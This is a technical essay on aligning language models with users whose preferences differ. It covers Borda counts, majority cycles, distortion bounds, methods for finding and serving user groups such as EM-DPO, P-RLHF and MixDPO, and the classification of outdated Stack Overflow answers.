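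Suppose somebody adds answer C, a clumsier version of the `urllib.request` code. The sixty users rank the answers A, B, C, and the forty rank them B, C, A. To keep the numbers simple, assume everyone always chooses according to their ranking.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

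A majority prefers A to both B and C, but B has the highest Borda count and would get the highest reward. If a moderator deleted C, which nobody ranks first, A would get the highest reward instead. So on a site where anyone can post an answer, adding a poor near-copy can change which of two better answers a model learns to give.

The result also depends on how often each answer appears in comparisons. Shirali and colleagues estimated preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys, treating each question's options as the answers. For 306 questions, changing how often each option appeared could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner. In one survey, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The third of four options won the Borda count, although Republicans, Democrats and everyone else each ranked it second or third. A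 modest change in how often the options appeared gave a different winner.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda counts and average scores rank answers in the same order if users' deviations from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every answer. This may be roughly true of small differences in taste, but not when one answer matters greatly to a few people. In their example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Pooled training would teach the chatbot to mention the grants less, which would greatly harm the students who need them.

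The Borda count also rewards people for misreporting their preferences. If the sixty users in the table pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would win.

### When the majority goes round in a circle

Sometimes no answer has majority support against all the others. Suppose users of the three original answers divide equally into groups with these rankings:

- Python 3, `requests`, Python 2
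- `requests`, Python 2, Python 3
- Python 2, Python 3, `requests`

Two-thirds of users prefer the Python 3 answer to the `requests` answer, two-thirds prefer the `requests` answer to the Python 2 answer, and two-thirds prefer the Python 2 answer to the Python 3 answer. This is called a Condorcet cycle. Each answer wins half of its comparisons overall, so a pooled reward model gives all three the same score, as it would if users had no preference among them. Training on these scores leaves the answers' relative probabilities the same as in the starting model.

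*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that cycles are common when every ranking is equally likely. Under that assumption, the probability of a cycle among three answers never falls below a fixed minimum, and a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Most people rank broken code last, so real rankings are less random, and cycles are probably rarer on a programming site.

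Nash learning from human feedback is a training method that can handle cycles. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in more than half of comparisons. Here it would give each answer a third of the time. If one answer beats all the others, Nash learning always gives that one.

### How far pooled training can fall short

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by dividing the best possible average score by the average score that a method achieves. They call the largest value of this ratio, over all possible groups of users, the method's distortion. Scores run from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ is the number of Bradley–Terry points which that range represents. When each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

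$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

even with an unlimited number of users. In the example of the sixty and forty, the largest difference is 6 points. With $\kappa = 6$, the limit is about 3. The example itself is milder. If each user's less favoured answer scores 0, the average is 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so choosing A gives a ratio of 1.33.

To prove the limit, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority who give one answer a score of 1 and all the others 0. The majority give that answer 0 and all the others a tiny positive score. The groups are sized to make every comparison split evenly, so no method can find the minority's answer, even though its average score is about three times that of any other answer when $\kappa = 6$.

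Nash learning achieves this limit, but pooled training does not. Gölz and colleagues showed that the distortion of pooled training is at most the square of the limit, or about 9. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered this bound to twice the limit, or about 6. For large $\kappa$, the new bound is close to the best possible, because Gölz and colleagues constructed cases where the distortion comes close to $\kappa$.

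These bounds leave out the penalty that keeps a trained model close to its starting model. With the penalty, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ when most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model hardly ever gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons at the expense of the answers the language model has to choose between. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee with the penalty. These results are all worst cases, so they don't show how much pooled training usually loses.

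### Four targets for a single model

A developer who wants something other than the Borda count has to decide what a single model should aim for. The table applies four possible targets to the groups of sixty and forty, ignoring the penalty. A user loses no points when the model gives their favourite answer. The worst-off target minimises the larger of the two groups' losses.

| Target | How often the model gives A | Points lost by the sixty | Points lost by the forty | Average loss |
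|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | never | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 33% | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Answers in proportion to support | 60% | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2.16 |
| Majority's choice | always | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a model trained on labels from unrepresentative contractors combines those contractors' preferences rather than society's.

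In economics, defenders of the average rely on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. The main drawback of the average is that a small group with extreme preferences can overrule everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. In the example, the forty users have a good reason for their strong preference, since they cannot use `requests` at all. But someone could feel just as strongly because of a grudge against the library's author, and both preferences would count equally in the average. Shirali and colleagues accept that choosing weights is a social and political question, and that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

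The average is also hard to learn from anonymous data, although Aouad and colleagues have a partial solution. If users' scores are spread symmetrically around the average, the answer that most users prefer in each pair also has the higher average score. Their sign estimator therefore chooses the scores that match as many of the recorded choices as possible. In a test on simulated copies of real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences to 8%, from 12% with ordinary reward learning. It would still choose A for the sixty and forty, because their preferences are not symmetric.

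Chakraborty and colleagues prefer to help the worst-off group, following an egalitarian principle from social choice theory. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, sorts users into groups and learns a reward model for each. At every step, it then trains the language model to raise the score of the group whose score is currently lowest. A tiny group that is hard to please could therefore determine the result for everyone. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a study of how to divide a limited amount of feedback between groups, describes a family of targets in which a single parameter controls how strongly to favour the worst-off group, so a developer can choose a compromise.

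As printed, MaxMin-RLHF compares the groups' reward scores directly, but the zero point of each group's scores is arbitrary, so adding a constant to one group's scores can change which group looks worst off. Measuring each group's loss from its own favourite answer, as in the table, would avoid this, but a one-point loss would still have to be equally bad for both groups.

In tests on Tulu2-7B, an open model, MaxMin-RLHF did better for both groups than pooled training on an even mixture. On one dataset, GPT-4 judged responses on behalf of each group. It preferred the MaxMin-RLHF model's responses to the original model's 57.8% of the time for one group and 55.6% for the other, compared with 55.9% and 52.6% for pooled training. These differences are small for a test with 50 prompts. Pooled training on a ten-to-one mixture did much worse for the smaller group, at 45%, but MaxMin-RLHF appears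 to have learned from an even mixture, so this comparison favours it. In an earlier test, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones. MaxMin-RLHF satisfied both, but a review can be positive and short, so the two preferences did not really conflict.

Following the majority avoids comparing how strongly different people feel, but it can make the result depend heavily on small changes in opinion. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show that when two groups are almost equal in size, both RLHF and Nash learning, without the penalty, always give the answer that the slightly larger group prefers. If a few people changed their minds, the model would switch completely. However, Nash learning has the best possible guarantee on the average score when each user supplies only one anonymous comparison, so a developer who cares about the average but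 has no information about users may do best to follow majorities.

Kim and colleagues want a model to give each answer about as often as people rank it first. Comparisons set upper limits on the share of users who rank each answer first, but don't fully reveal it. If 60% of users prefer A to B, no more than 40% can rank B first. The method finds the lowest such limit for each answer and has the model give answers in proportion to these limits. In the earlier table with A, B and C, the limits are 60%, 40% and 0%, which equal the actual shares.

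Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's choice beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons, but some films with supporters were never recommended. The proportional method won only 60% of comparisons, but it recommended every film at least 49% as often as its share of supporters would justify. It also gave people less to gain from misreporting their preferences. Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned a small language model on simulated preferences about the style of its responses. The same measure of proportionality was 0.38 with DPO and 0.50 with the proportional method, while the win rate against the original model fell from 84.8% to 84.0%.

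A proportional model chooses at random which users' favourite answer to give. In the example, 52% of users would get their favourite on any one occasion, compared with 60% if the model always gave A. Alipour and Goyal prove that the distortion of choosing a random user's favourite grows with the number of answers, because an answer that a few people love may be useless to everyone else. Kim and colleagues include a setting that gradually moves their method from proportionality towards the majority's choice, and they prove that no method can fully satisfy both aims. For programming questions, a response could also give both pieces of code and explain when to use each, so the model wouldn't need to choose between them at random.

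All these targets assume that every user gets the same answer or the same mix of answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show that this can lower the average score. If two equally large groups prefer different answers, and each scores its favourite 1 and the other 0, any single mix averages 0.5, whereas giving each group its favourite averages 1. Their method uses known group memberships and guarantees every group a result close to the best that comparisons allow. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. In the worst-served group, the best single mix scored on average 1.08 times as high as their method and 1.28 times as high as Nash learning.

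## Telling groups of users apart and serving each

To give each group of users the answer it prefers, a developer has to know which groups exist and who belongs to each. Some kinds of preference data cannot show this, no matter how much the developer collects.

### What pairs hide and choices among three reveal

Suppose a question has a short answer (A), a medium-length one (B) and a long one (C). In one population, half of the users like brevity and rank the answers A-B-C, and the other half like detail and rank them C-B-A. In another population, all six possible orders are equally common.

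| What the data record | Two opposed groups | All six orders equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Users who prefer A to B | 50% | 50% |
| Users who prefer B to C | 50% | 50% |
| Users who prefer A to C | 50% | 50% |
| Users whose favourite is A | 50% | 33% |
| Users whose favourite is B | 0% | 33% |
| Users whose favourite is C | 50% | 33% |

Anonymous comparisons of two answers give the same results in both populations, but asking each user to pick a favourite from all three tells the populations apart. The difference matters because one brief model and one detailed model would suit everybody in the first population but fail the one-third of the second who prefer B.

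Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a more general version. They assume that a user's score for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as length, and that the weights vary between users. Their proof for pairs gives half of the users one set of weights and the other half the opposite weights. Every comparison between two answers then splits evenly, whatever the weights are, but with three answers the split depends on the weights. If each step in length adds three points for one group and subtracts three for the other, B, the middle-length answer, is the favourite of 4.7% of users under the Plackett–Luce model, compared with 33% if nobody cares about length.

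With unlimited users, one choice per user among three or more answers is enough to recover the full distribution of users' weights, according to a result from econometrics. The result requires that the answers vary freely in every feature and that a user's weights be independent of the questions and answers the user sees.

Without shared features, telling even two types of user apart requires rankings of at least four answers. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts an older theorem about rankings of a fixed set of answers by $k$ user types. If the rankings contain $2k-1$ answers or fewer, two different sets of types can fit them equally well. Suppose half of the users rank four answers A-B-C-D and half rank them B-A-D-C. Rankings of any three of these answers would look the same if the two halves instead ranked all four A-B-D-C and B-A-C-D, so they can't show whether the users who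 put A above B are the ones who put C above D.

### What repeated choices by one person add

An answer may win 73% of comparisons because everyone is 73% likely to pick it, or because 73% of people always do. Knowing which choices came from the same person also helps distinguish these cases. Two choices from different people disagree 39% of the time in both cases. Two choices from the same person also disagree 39% of the time in the first case, but never in the second.

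Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a measurement:

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

The left side is the rate at which two people disagree minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves. On the right, $\tau$ is the variance between people in which way they lean, so it measures lasting disagreement. The formula requires a person's two labels to be independent given that person's lasting preference, so it would overstate $\tau$ if people repeated their first answer from memory.

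A forced choice can also hide people who have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats cannot reveal how many there are, but letting people abstain or declare a tie does. They simulated three kinds of question, calling for averaging out noise, personalising, or asking the user for more information, and gave all three the same overall splits. A rule that used only anonymous pairs did little better than guessing, even with 512 labels per question. Only repeats and abstentions together reliably identified all three kinds.

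A developer could instead learn one user's weights from many varied comparisons. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model may have thousands of features.

### What follows for votes and acceptances

Vote totals contain even less information than anonymous pairs, because they don't show how many answers each voter approved. Suppose 300 people from the two opposed groups vote, and half of each group upvote only their favourite while the other half upvote their top two. Each answer gets 150 votes. In the scattered population, 450 people who each upvote one favourite produce the same totals, so readers can't tell the two populations apart from the totals alone.

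Acceptance looks more promising, though it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. An asker who gets three or more answers chooses one of them, which is the kind of data the theorem requires, and the public records identify the asker's account. But a user's preferences are closely connected with the answers that user sees, because Python 2 programmers ask different questions from Python 3 programmers, and people write answers to suit the asker. The asker may also have read only the top answer.

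### Guessing types and fitting scores in turn

When the data do contain enough information, the usual way to find user types is expectation–maximisation, or EM. It alternates between guessing who belongs to which type and fitting each type's scores. Chidambaram and colleagues' version, EM-DPO, works as follows:

1. Make $K$ copies of the starting model, one per type, and assume that the types are equally common. (In practice, a rough clustering of the data supplies the first guess, since identical copies would stay identical.)
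2. For each user, calculate how probable each copy makes that user's choices, and turn the results into a probability that the user belongs to each type.
3. Train each copy with DPO on everyone's choices, weighting each user by the probability that they belong to that copy's type.
4. Set each type's share of the population to its average probability, and repeat from step 2.

Step 2 uses the formula

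$$\gamma_{u,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(c_{u,j})}{\sum_{l}\eta_l \prod_j P_l(c_{u,j})},$$

where $\eta_k$ is the share of type $k$ and $P_k(c_{u,j})$ is the probability that copy $k$ gives to user $u$'s $j$-th choice. Suppose there are two equally common types, and one copy gives each of a user's choices a probability of 0.8 while the other gives 0.4. After one choice, the user has a 67% chance of belonging to the first type. After three choices, the chance is 89%.

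The researchers tested the value of a third option by simulating users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user chose once between phrases describing themselves. The table shows how often the best of the trained models for each personality predicted that personality's choices.

| Training method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
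| DPO on each personality, with types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Pooled DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

The third option improved results for the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to training with known user types remained. The theorem assumes unlimited users, and a single choice gives little information about the user who made it. Personality 3, the largest group, did better with pooled training than with either version of EM-DPO.

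A second test had 1,500 simulated users who each answered 32 opinion questions in line with polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. EM-DPO's average accuracy across the countries was 73.5%, compared with 73.0% for pooled DPO and 74.0% when users' countries were known, so even perfect knowledge of the groups added only one point over pooled DPO. The paper emphasises that EM-DPO separated preferred from rejected answers by wider margins, but wider margins don't mean that a model ranks more pairs correctly.

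A mixture also has to serve users whose group is unknown. Chidambaram and colleagues combine the copies into one model that keeps the worst-served group's loss as small as possible. On the opinion data, this loss was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for pooled DPO.

### MoPLEx and longer rankings

MoPLEx applies EM to whole rankings, using the list version of DPO. Short rankings can be too little to determine the user types, so MoPLEx lengthens each ranking by adding answers written by the base model, in no particular order, below the ones people ranked. Scoring many answers with many models takes a lot of memory, so MoPLEx computes exact scores for a few answers and estimates the rest from how the score changes with the input. This cut memory use by up to two-thirds, and the estimates were within 5% of the exact scores.

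Li, Wang and colleagues tested it with a 0.6-billion-parameter model on two datasets. UltraFeedback ranks four answers by each of four criteria, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and the researchers treated each criterion as a user type. PERSONA has pairwise choices for 12 demographic profiles.

| Method | Types found, UltraFeedback | Types found, PERSONA | Pairs ranked correctly, UltraFeedback | Pairs ranked correctly, PERSONA |
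|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | – | – | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 18.3% | 59.3% | 49.6% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% | 75.0% | 76.4% |

EM-DPO barely beat the 25% accuracy expected from guessing among four criteria. Tests with parts of MoPLEx removed help explain its lead. On UltraFeedback, its accuracy fell from 75.0% to 65.5% when one model replaced the four, and to 70.7% without the extra answers. The 70.7% is surprisingly high, because four types and four answers are well within the range where, by the theorem, types can be undetermined. But the theorem shows only that ambiguous cases exist, and real criteria may not be among them.

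The researchers used criteria and profiles they knew to differ as the user types, and kept only the UltraFeedback questions on which the criteria gave different rankings. Real users may not fall into such distinct groups. Placing the extra answers last is also risky. A separate check supported this order for 81% of them, but the base model was small. On a programming question with old human answers, a current model's answer might well be the best in the list.

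Evidence from real people is much weaker. Shashidhar and colleagues learned a numerical description of the preferences of each of 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They used these descriptions to divide the people into two groups and trained a reward model for each. These models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for a single model. All three results are close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether grouping helps.

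### A learned description of each user

Types are coarse, and a user may fit none of them. P-RLHF, the method that Li, Zhou and colleagues propose, learns a separate description of each user and gives it to a single language model. The description, called an embedding, is a short series of number vectors placed before the question, as if it were extra words. Each user's embedding is a common part plus a personal part:

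$$e_u = e_0 + o_u.$$

Training adjusts the embeddings and the language model together, using DPO. Half of the loss uses each user's own embedding, and the other half uses only $e_0$, so that the model can also serve users who weren't in the training data. Each comparison must be labeled with the user who made it. Users can also add a written description of themselves, which the model takes as input along with the embedding.

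The first test used ten simulated readers of summaries, seven who always preferred the longer of two and three who always preferred the shorter. P-RLHF wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. Li, Zhou and colleagues count this as a success, because an empty summary is the best answer for someone who always wants less. The result shows that the model separated the groups without being told about them, but also that a personalised model can take a simple pattern in someone's choices to an extreme that no real person would want.

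The data from real users came from PRISM, whose 1,500 participants also described themselves and their preferences in writing. All the models had access to these descriptions. GPT-4o, playing each user, judged P-RLHF's answers at least as good as ordinary DPO's in 62% to 66% of 76 cases. The researchers counted ties as wins for both sides, so two equally good models could both score above 50%. In a larger test with 70 users, a version of P-RLHF that ignored the written descriptions won or tied 65% of 256 comparisons.

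The version that performed best on PRISM built each user's embedding as a weighted mixture of a few shared embeddings. This uses fewer parameters and lets users with similar tastes share data.

### Shared features with individual weights

Two reward-model methods are built around the same idea. *LoRe* (2025) learns a small set of features that all users share and gives each user a weight for every feature:

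$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

Here $\phi_k(x,y)$ is the answer's score on feature $k$, and $w_{u,k}$ is how much user $u$ cares about that feature. Suppose there are two features, convenience and freedom from installation. The `requests` answer scores 5 on convenience and 0 on freedom from installation, and the `urllib.request` answer scores 0 and 5. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 rates the two answers 4 and 1, while a user with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 rates them 0.5 and 4.5. The same weights predict how each user will rate answers to other questions.

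The features usually have no names. Training finds $K$ directions, shared by all users, in an existing reward model's numerical summaries of answers. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes fitting these directions and each user's personal weights together to maximise the Bradley–Terry probability of the users' recorded choices. For a new user, LoRe keeps the directions fixed and learns only the $K$ weights, which takes a handful of comparisons instead of thousands.

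*PAL* (2024) starts from $K$ typical sets of preferences, or prototypes. Each user's ideal is a weighted mixture of them, and an answer's reward depends on how well it matches that ideal. In the version that *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses for comparison, the reward is the product of the answer's vector and the user's ideal vector, so PAL's formula is almost the same as LoRe's. A mixture of types is the special case in which every user puts all their weight on one prototype. Another version of PAL lets the prototypes change with the question, so a user can want brief code but long explanations.

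All these methods need to know which comparisons came from the same user, so none could learn from Stack Overflow's vote totals.

### When differences between users help

Findings conflict on whether personalised reward models work better than pooled ones. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Rezk and colleagues in which non-personalised models often matched or beat personalised ones, both at predicting choices and in the quality of the resulting answers. Kang then asks when an approach that shares features across users but weights them individually should succeed.

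Whether a model can learn the features of answers separately depends on how varied the users are. If everyone weighs convenience and freedom from installation in the same proportion, their choices reveal only the combined score, and the model cannot separate the two. Users with different weights reveal different combined scores for the same answers, which lets the model tell the features apart. Kang's condition requires the users' weights together to cover every direction in which an error about the features could change some user's best answer.

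When the condition holds, the total loss of a simple learner that always acts on its current best guess stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. When the condition fails, the loss of every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. Because the condition is necessary and sufficient, the disagreement that pooled training treats as noise makes learning efficient here.

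The theorem assumes that the system knows who each user is, that every user's favourite answer beats the alternatives by a clear margin, and that the formula of shared features holds. It therefore doesn't settle the disagreement between the experiments, but it suggests that they may disagree because the users in some datasets are too alike, which leaves a personalised method few differences to use.

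### Differences in strength alone

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, model something narrower, which is how strongly people prefer one answer to another. DPO multiplies every score difference by the same number, $\beta$. A large $\beta$ means that even a small difference should produce a consistent choice. MixDPO lets $\beta$ vary from one comparison to the next and learns its distribution:

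$$L = -\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the preferred and rejected answers before multiplication by $\beta$. The method needs only anonymous pairs. It comes in two versions, which use different families of distributions, the log-normal and the gamma.

The effect is greatest on comparisons that the model gets badly wrong. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05 or 0.15 with equal probability, and $\Delta$ is −30. Ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.095, while the force under MixDPO is 0.047. MixDPO in effect treats a surprising choice as probably coming from someone who didn't care much.

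Imai and colleagues trained two small models on three datasets. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained models' answers to those of the supervised fine-tuned model each started from.

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia 2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
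| Community Alignment, Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 11.2 points on Pythia 2.8B came from the gamma version of MixDPO on PRISM. On Anthropic HH, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the same version lost 11.1 points with Pythia and 16.7 with Llama. Imai and colleagues say that MixDPO gains less on this dataset because its annotators disagree less, but only the log-normal version gained there. The log-normal version never did worse than DPO, so it is the safer choice.

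MixDPO cannot tell groups apart because its $\beta$ is always positive, which assumes that everyone agrees on which answer is better. It treats a Python 2 user who firmly rejects the Python 3 answer as someone who weakly prefers it. Even so, on PRISM, MixDPO widened the margin between preferred and rejected answers for people of different ages, genders and levels of education. This is some evidence that it doesn't sacrifice smaller groups, at least when they mostly prefer the same answers as everyone else.

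### Learning from an anonymous crowd

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, combine anonymous pairs with a few questions to each new user. Their method, P3L, dates from October 2026 and has four steps:

1. Represent each option as a vector, and subtract the rejected option's vector from the preferred one's in every comparison.
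2. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to extract a few main directions from these differences. Keep each direction and its opposite.
3. Ask a new user to make a few comparisons, and give more weight to the directions that predict the user's choices well.
4. Add up the weighted directions to get a personal reward, and train a model on it.

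The method is consistent with the proof that anonymous pairs cannot reveal user types, because it makes little use of the crowd's choices. Reversing a user's choice changes the difference vector $d$ to $-d$, but leaves $dd^\top$, the product the analysis uses to measure variation, unchanged. The choices affect the directions only through the average difference, which is zero when opposed groups balance. The directions therefore mainly describe how the options differ, and nearly all the information about taste comes from the new user's own answers.

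That could be enough for many purposes. For example, if a set of programming answers varies mainly in length, age and use of extra libraries, a few questions would show where a new user stands on each. But P3L could miss a direction that matters to users if it accounts for little of the variation between options. In simulated control tasks, such as driving and moving a robot arm, P3L predicted new users' choices more accurately than Variational Preference Learning, an earlier method that needs to know who made each comparison. Kalra and colleagues did not test P3L on language models.

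### Stating needs in the prompt

A user can also tell the model, "I use Python 3 and cannot install libraries." This needs no preference data or training, and the user can correct it at any time.

Li, Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches using six simulated users who wanted, for example, concise or friendly answers. P-RLHF inferred these preferences from the users' past choices. The baseline was the same 7-billion-parameter base model without preference training, given a prompt that stated the user's preferences exactly. GPT-4 judged P-RLHF's answers better 70% of the time on average, ranging from 48% to 90% across users.

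Surprisingly, the model did better when it guessed a preference than when it was told the preference. This is probably because preference training taught the model to act on what it had learned, while an older, small model often fails to follow style instructions consistently. Models have since become much better at following instructions, so the result is probably weak evidence of how well a prompt works today.

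In the PRISM results, which come from real people, adding a learned embedding helped even when the model could read the user's own description, which suggests that people leave out some of what they want. On the original 20 users, an embedding alone did no better than ordinary DPO with the description, winning or tying 51% of comparisons. The embedding and the description seem to complement each other.

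More recent work suggests that the main difficulty is recognising which answer suits a user. According to *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), when a language model writes several answers to a prompt, one usually suits the user well, but general reward models seldom pick it out. A small ranking model trained to find it did better than reward models more than 200 times its size. A programming site already has several candidate answers, so it could use such a ranking model without training a language model.

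Model judges may have the same difficulty, which weakens most of the comparisons above. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), scores from trained reward models and strong model judges correlated at only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalised answers. Trained human annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so the best judge of a personalised answer is probably the user it was written for. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also found that no reward model exceeded 76% accuracy in any of its subject areas.

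Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, that a model may fall back on stereotypes when a prompt gives a person's country or age. Checking the results against the whole population may not catch this. In their hypothetical example, one group chooses an option 80% of the time, another group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time, and the model swaps the two rates. The model matches the overall figure of 50% exactly but misrepresents both groups.

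When a user's circumstance is known, such as a software version or a ban on new libraries, stating it in the prompt works better than training a model to infer it. The prompt can state the fact exactly, whereas a model would need several of the user's past choices to infer it and could still be wrong. Training is more useful for tastes that people find hard to describe or don't know they have.

### Too little data about each user

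Most users have few recorded choices, so estimates of their weights can be badly wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods with shared features for estimating each user's weights separately and treating the estimates as certain. Its method learns a range of plausible weights for each user and draws on patterns that users share.

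The system can also choose which answers a new user compares. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), it shows the user the pair whose comparison would reduce its uncertainty the most, updates the weights and repeats. Some comparisons are much more informative than others. In the earlier example, sixty users favour `requests` by three points and forty favour `urllib.request` by six, so a new user's choice between these two answers would identify their group with at least 93% confidence. If the sixty chose the first answer to another question 60% of the time and the forty chose it 50% of the time, a new user's choice of that answer would raise the probability that they belong to the larger group only from 60% to 64%.

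The same paper acknowledges that, even with good questions, its method may find no way to improve on the ordinary answer for some users. A sensible system would use the pooled model for them, as P-RLHF does for users it hasn't seen before.

### Misreported preferences

People who know that their feedback trains a shared model have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two users favour answer A by three points each, a third favours B by five, and the model will give everyone the answer with the higher total. A wins by six points to five, but if the third user claims a preference of seven points, B wins.

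Park and colleagues (2024) address this problem in work on preference training with varied users, which also inspired the experiment by Shashidhar and colleagues. Park's team draws on mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people do best by being honest. A standard rule charges people for the loss their report causes others. The third user's exaggeration would make the other two lose six points, so the third user would have to pay six to gain five, and would do better to tell the truth. This requires a currency that everyone values. Stack Overflow's reputation points might work, since the site already charges a small amount for downvoting an answer.

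Personalisation gives users less reason to exaggerate their preferences. If a user's feedback mainly affects their own answers, exaggerating a dislike of `requests` gives them a model that avoids `requests` more than they want. But the parts of the model that users share can still be manipulated. A company that wanted to promote its own library could create many accounts with the same fake preference, and an EM method would treat them as a real user type or shift an existing type towards them.

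### Matters of fact

Some preferences should not be personalised. A user who wants secure code may mistakenly upvote several answers with a security flaw. Those votes may look like a preference for short code, and a personalised model would then give the user more flawed code.

Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest that P-RLHF's common part, $e_0$, can represent preferences that users share, including those for factual accuracy and safety. However, the formula doesn't confine judgments of fact to the common part. The personal part can change any aspect of an answer, and training rewards it for predicting a user's mistakes as well as their tastes.

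A priority rule would be stricter. It would first rule out answers that are false or don't run on the user's system, then personalise only the choice among the rest. For the question about requesting a URL, a Python 3 user could still get either `urllib.request` or `requests`, depending on taste, but not `urllib.urlopen`, however many upvotes it had received in the past.

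## When a technical answer counts as outdated

To rule out answers that don't run on a user's system, a developer first has to identify them. The word "outdated" is too loose for this, because people also use it for code that works but has a better replacement and for code that has merely gone out of fashion.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, divide outdated answers into two classes. A legacy answer still works for some users, although a newer one may be better. An invalid answer once worked but now produces errors. The table applies these classes to five cases that are often called by the same name.

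| Case | Does the code run? | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from the software | Only on old versions | `urllib.urlopen`, which Python 3 lacks | Legacy on Python 2, invalid on Python 3 |
| Officially deprecated | Yes, until its removal | `CGIHTTPRequestHandler`, an old way for a web server to run scripts | Legacy |
| Supported but out of fashion | Yes | Python's `sched` module | Legacy at most |
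| Valid for one version only | Only on that version | An answer for the web framework Rails before version 3.0.0 | Depends on the user's version |
| Wrong from the start | No, and it never did | Code with a typing error | Neither |

An answer can also be too new for the version a user has. Code that uses recent Python features fails for someone whose employer has not upgraded Python, even though the code is not outdated.

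Software projects themselves use the term "deprecated", but it has several meanings. In *Formalize the concept of "soft deprecation" (don't schedule removal) in PEP 387*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, one participant called the term overloaded because it could mean that a feature was no longer recommended, would stay without further improvement, or was scheduled for removal.

*PEP 387* (Peterson, 2009), Python's policy on such changes, has distinguished soft from hard deprecation since 2023. Programmers should avoid a soft-deprecated feature in new code, but it is safe in existing code, gives no warning and has no removal date. A hard-deprecated feature usually triggers a warning when a program runs. It then has to stay for at least two yearly releases, and preferably five years, before the developers remove it. For example, the class in the table has been deprecated since version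 3.13, and the Python documentation lists it under *Pending removal in Python 3.15*. An answer that uses a deprecated feature can therefore keep working for years after the deprecation is announced.

An answer is outdated only if it was once correct. An answer that was always wrong may look the same to a reader whose code fails, but its votes should be treated differently, because early votes for an outdated answer were reasonable at the time, while votes for code that never ran were always a mistake.

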